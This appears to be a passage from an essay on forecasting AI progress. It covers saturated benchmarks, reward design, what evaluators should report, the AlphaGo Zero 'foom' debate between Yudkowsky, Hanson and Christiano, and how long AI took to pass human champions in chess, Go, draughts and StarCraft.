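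A test can also hide differences when scores reach or approach its maximum. Qian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OneDemo*, trained simulated robots to adapt a single successful demonstration to new object positions, rewarding only success. On an assembly task, their five runs succeeded 46% of the time on average before RL and varied widely, mostly because the timing of each movement started out random. After RL, all five scored 100%, so the test could no longer distinguish them. On a harder task, pulling an object with a stick, the average rose only from 23% to 57%, and the runs still varied. On easy chess puzzles, Shen and colleagues' strongest models appeared to improve more slowly because they were already close to the maximum score.

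The effect of demonstrations also depends on the reward. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) compared RL from a random start with RL from an imitator in a simulated table game, where a player can lose by moving its own peg into its goal. When the reward depended only on goals, starting from the imitator cut these accidents from 34% of games to 13%, but this difference was uncertain because it came largely from two of the five random starts. When the student was also rewarded for smaller steps, the starting point made no detectable difference. The comparison of weak, middling and strong teachers should therefore include more than one kind of feedback. If the students' final levels differ under imitation but converge under RL, the reward has probably replaced the teachers as the source of further improvement.

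### What evaluators should report

Forecasters can estimate likelihood ratios much more reliably if evaluators report five things:

- which standard the student passed, how many teachers it had and how often they made the same mistakes
- whether the feedback came from the teachers' outputs, people's opinions or an automatic check
- scores at several temperatures and several values of k, for both the base model and the student
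- performance plotted against the amount of training, including runs that the developer abandoned
- the estimated headroom, and how the evaluator estimated it

Reporting several values of k matters because pass@1 and pass@k can support different forecasts. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, more RL kept raising pass@1, but pass@16 stayed almost flat or fell slightly for the three largest of the four models. Using the same amount of computation for more pretraining often raised pass@16 more than using it for RL. A developer who reported only pass@1 would make RL look like the better way to extend what the models could solve.

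Repeated runs also matter. In an early single-run comparison in *KlaskTron-IL*, starting from an imitator seemed to make the student worse when rewards were frequent, but the effect disappeared with more runs and a different opponent.

### What three researchers drew from AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero is a useful test of this kind of reasoning because several researchers wrote down what they learned from it. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (MIRI, October 2017), Yudkowsky argued that it was evidence for his side of a long disagreement with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky thought that a better basic design could make an AI system's abilities grow very quickly. Hanson expected broad ability to require a lot of accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts, developed by companies across an economy.

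Yudkowsky emphasised that AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, yet was stronger and simpler in design than earlier versions. Go programs had also gone from being no match for professionals to far surpassing them in about two years. Yudkowsky admitted that he lost money betting against AlphaGo's speed of improvement. The lost bet doesn't make his argument wrong, because a result that surprises both sides can still favour the side that gave it the higher probability.

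Hanson replied that the result was not very surprising, because simple, general methods had long beaten people at narrow tasks such as sorting lists, and AlphaGo Zero was another such method. The disagreement was about whether a single system could outgrow the rest of the world across tasks as varied as those in the whole economy, and Hanson's likelihood ratio for that question was close to 1.

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano hoped that "thinking longer" could replace search in a training loop like AlphaGo Zero's for other tasks, and make a system more capable without changing its goals for the worse. A reader pointed out that every game of Go ends with a winner, which corrects the network's mistakes, but a system that thinks for longer may have nothing comparable to correct it.

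By 2026, Yudkowsky's claim about simple designs had held up well, because large language models use similar general methods to write, program and do mathematics. The claim that human knowledge can be discarded has not carried over as well. Shen and colleagues note that learning only from experience is not yet practical for language-model reasoning, and AlphaStar did badly without human data.

Hanson was right that AlphaGo Zero was a narrow system and that success at Go would not by itself produce broad ability. So far, no single system has outgrown the rest of the world. His expectations about the speed of progress have been less accurate. Erdil (2025) recounts in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that Hanson asked AI experts in 2012 how far their fields had come in 20 years, and their answers implied that human-level AI was a century or more away. Progress since then has been much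 faster, and general-purpose models have needed fewer specialised parts than Hanson expected.

Part of Christiano's idea has also held up. Developers now train language models on the models' own long attempts at problems, and the models learn to solve those problems more reliably. But much of this training relies on automatic checks, and no one has yet proven that longer thinking keeps a system's goals intact.

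In a later debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano estimated that DeepMind's Go programs had been about ten years ahead of the previous trend. He thought such jumps were most likely in fields with little earlier investment, such as Go, and that progress would become more predictable as AI grew into a large industry. METR's measurements so far seem to fit this, since time horizons have grown very quickly but along a fairly clear trend.

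### How long AI took to pass human champions

AI Impacts (2020), a research group, collected histories of how long AI took to cross the range of human ability on various tasks. Its chess history, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), starts with a 1957 program rated about 800. In 2006, a program rated 2902 overtook the highest-rated person, and by 2020 the best program was rated 3558. The average gain was therefore

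- (2902 − 800) / 49 = 43 points a year before programs passed the best people
- (3558 − 2902) / 14 = 47 points a year afterwards.

Progress did not slow at the human level, as one would expect from the discovery argument. But this is only rough evidence, because the 1957 rating comes from a diagram with no stated source, ratings from different pools of players are hard to compare, and computers became much faster throughout. Many of the programs also relied on search and handwritten rules, so human players were not their teachers in the usual sense.

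In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) takes AlphaGo's victories in 2017 as the point when programs passed the best players. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) uses a 1994 match in which the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, who then withdrew because of illness. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa (2020) uses AlphaStar's 2018 win over a strong professional, though that win doesn't show that AlphaStar was better than every human player.

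| Game | From beginner to roughly the best human level | Further progress by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 49 years | at least 14 years |
| Go | more than 30 years | at least 3 years |
| Draughts | about 38 years | 13 years, until researchers solved the game in 2007 |
| StarCraft | about 21 years | at least 2 years |

These histories support the view that progress does not naturally stop at the best human level. In draughts, progress by this measure ended only when researchers worked out how to guarantee a draw from the starting position. The handicap games that Astral Codex Ten describes suggest that the chess result has held up since 2020.

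The long crossing times have been a worse guide. AI Impacts found that image classification took only three years to go from an untrained person's level to a trained person's, and METR's time horizons are now doubling every few months. The histories also describe whole fields, in which researchers kept inventing new methods. AlphaGo Zero went from random play to a superhuman level in three days, after the field had spent decades getting there. The time a field took is therefore poor evidence of whether a single training run will keep improving, and a run that levels off is equally poor evidence that the field will stop.

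Erdil thinks extrapolating a trend is often more reliable for tasks AI can already do to some extent, but works badly for tasks it can't yet do. In 2013, for example, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne expected computers to remain limited to tasks for which programmers could write explicit procedures. A 2016 table of AI's abilities by the researcher Andrew Ng left out programming, mathematics and answering questions, which are now among AI's main uses. For new tasks, Erdil recommends considering how much computation and data the task needs, and how hard it is to get a reward signal.

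By that reasoning, a forecaster could extend a student's own curve to predict its progress at programming, allowing for a possible limit. To predict whether the same student will become good at running a company, the forecaster would do better to ask how many examples exist and how long it takes to learn whether a decision was good.
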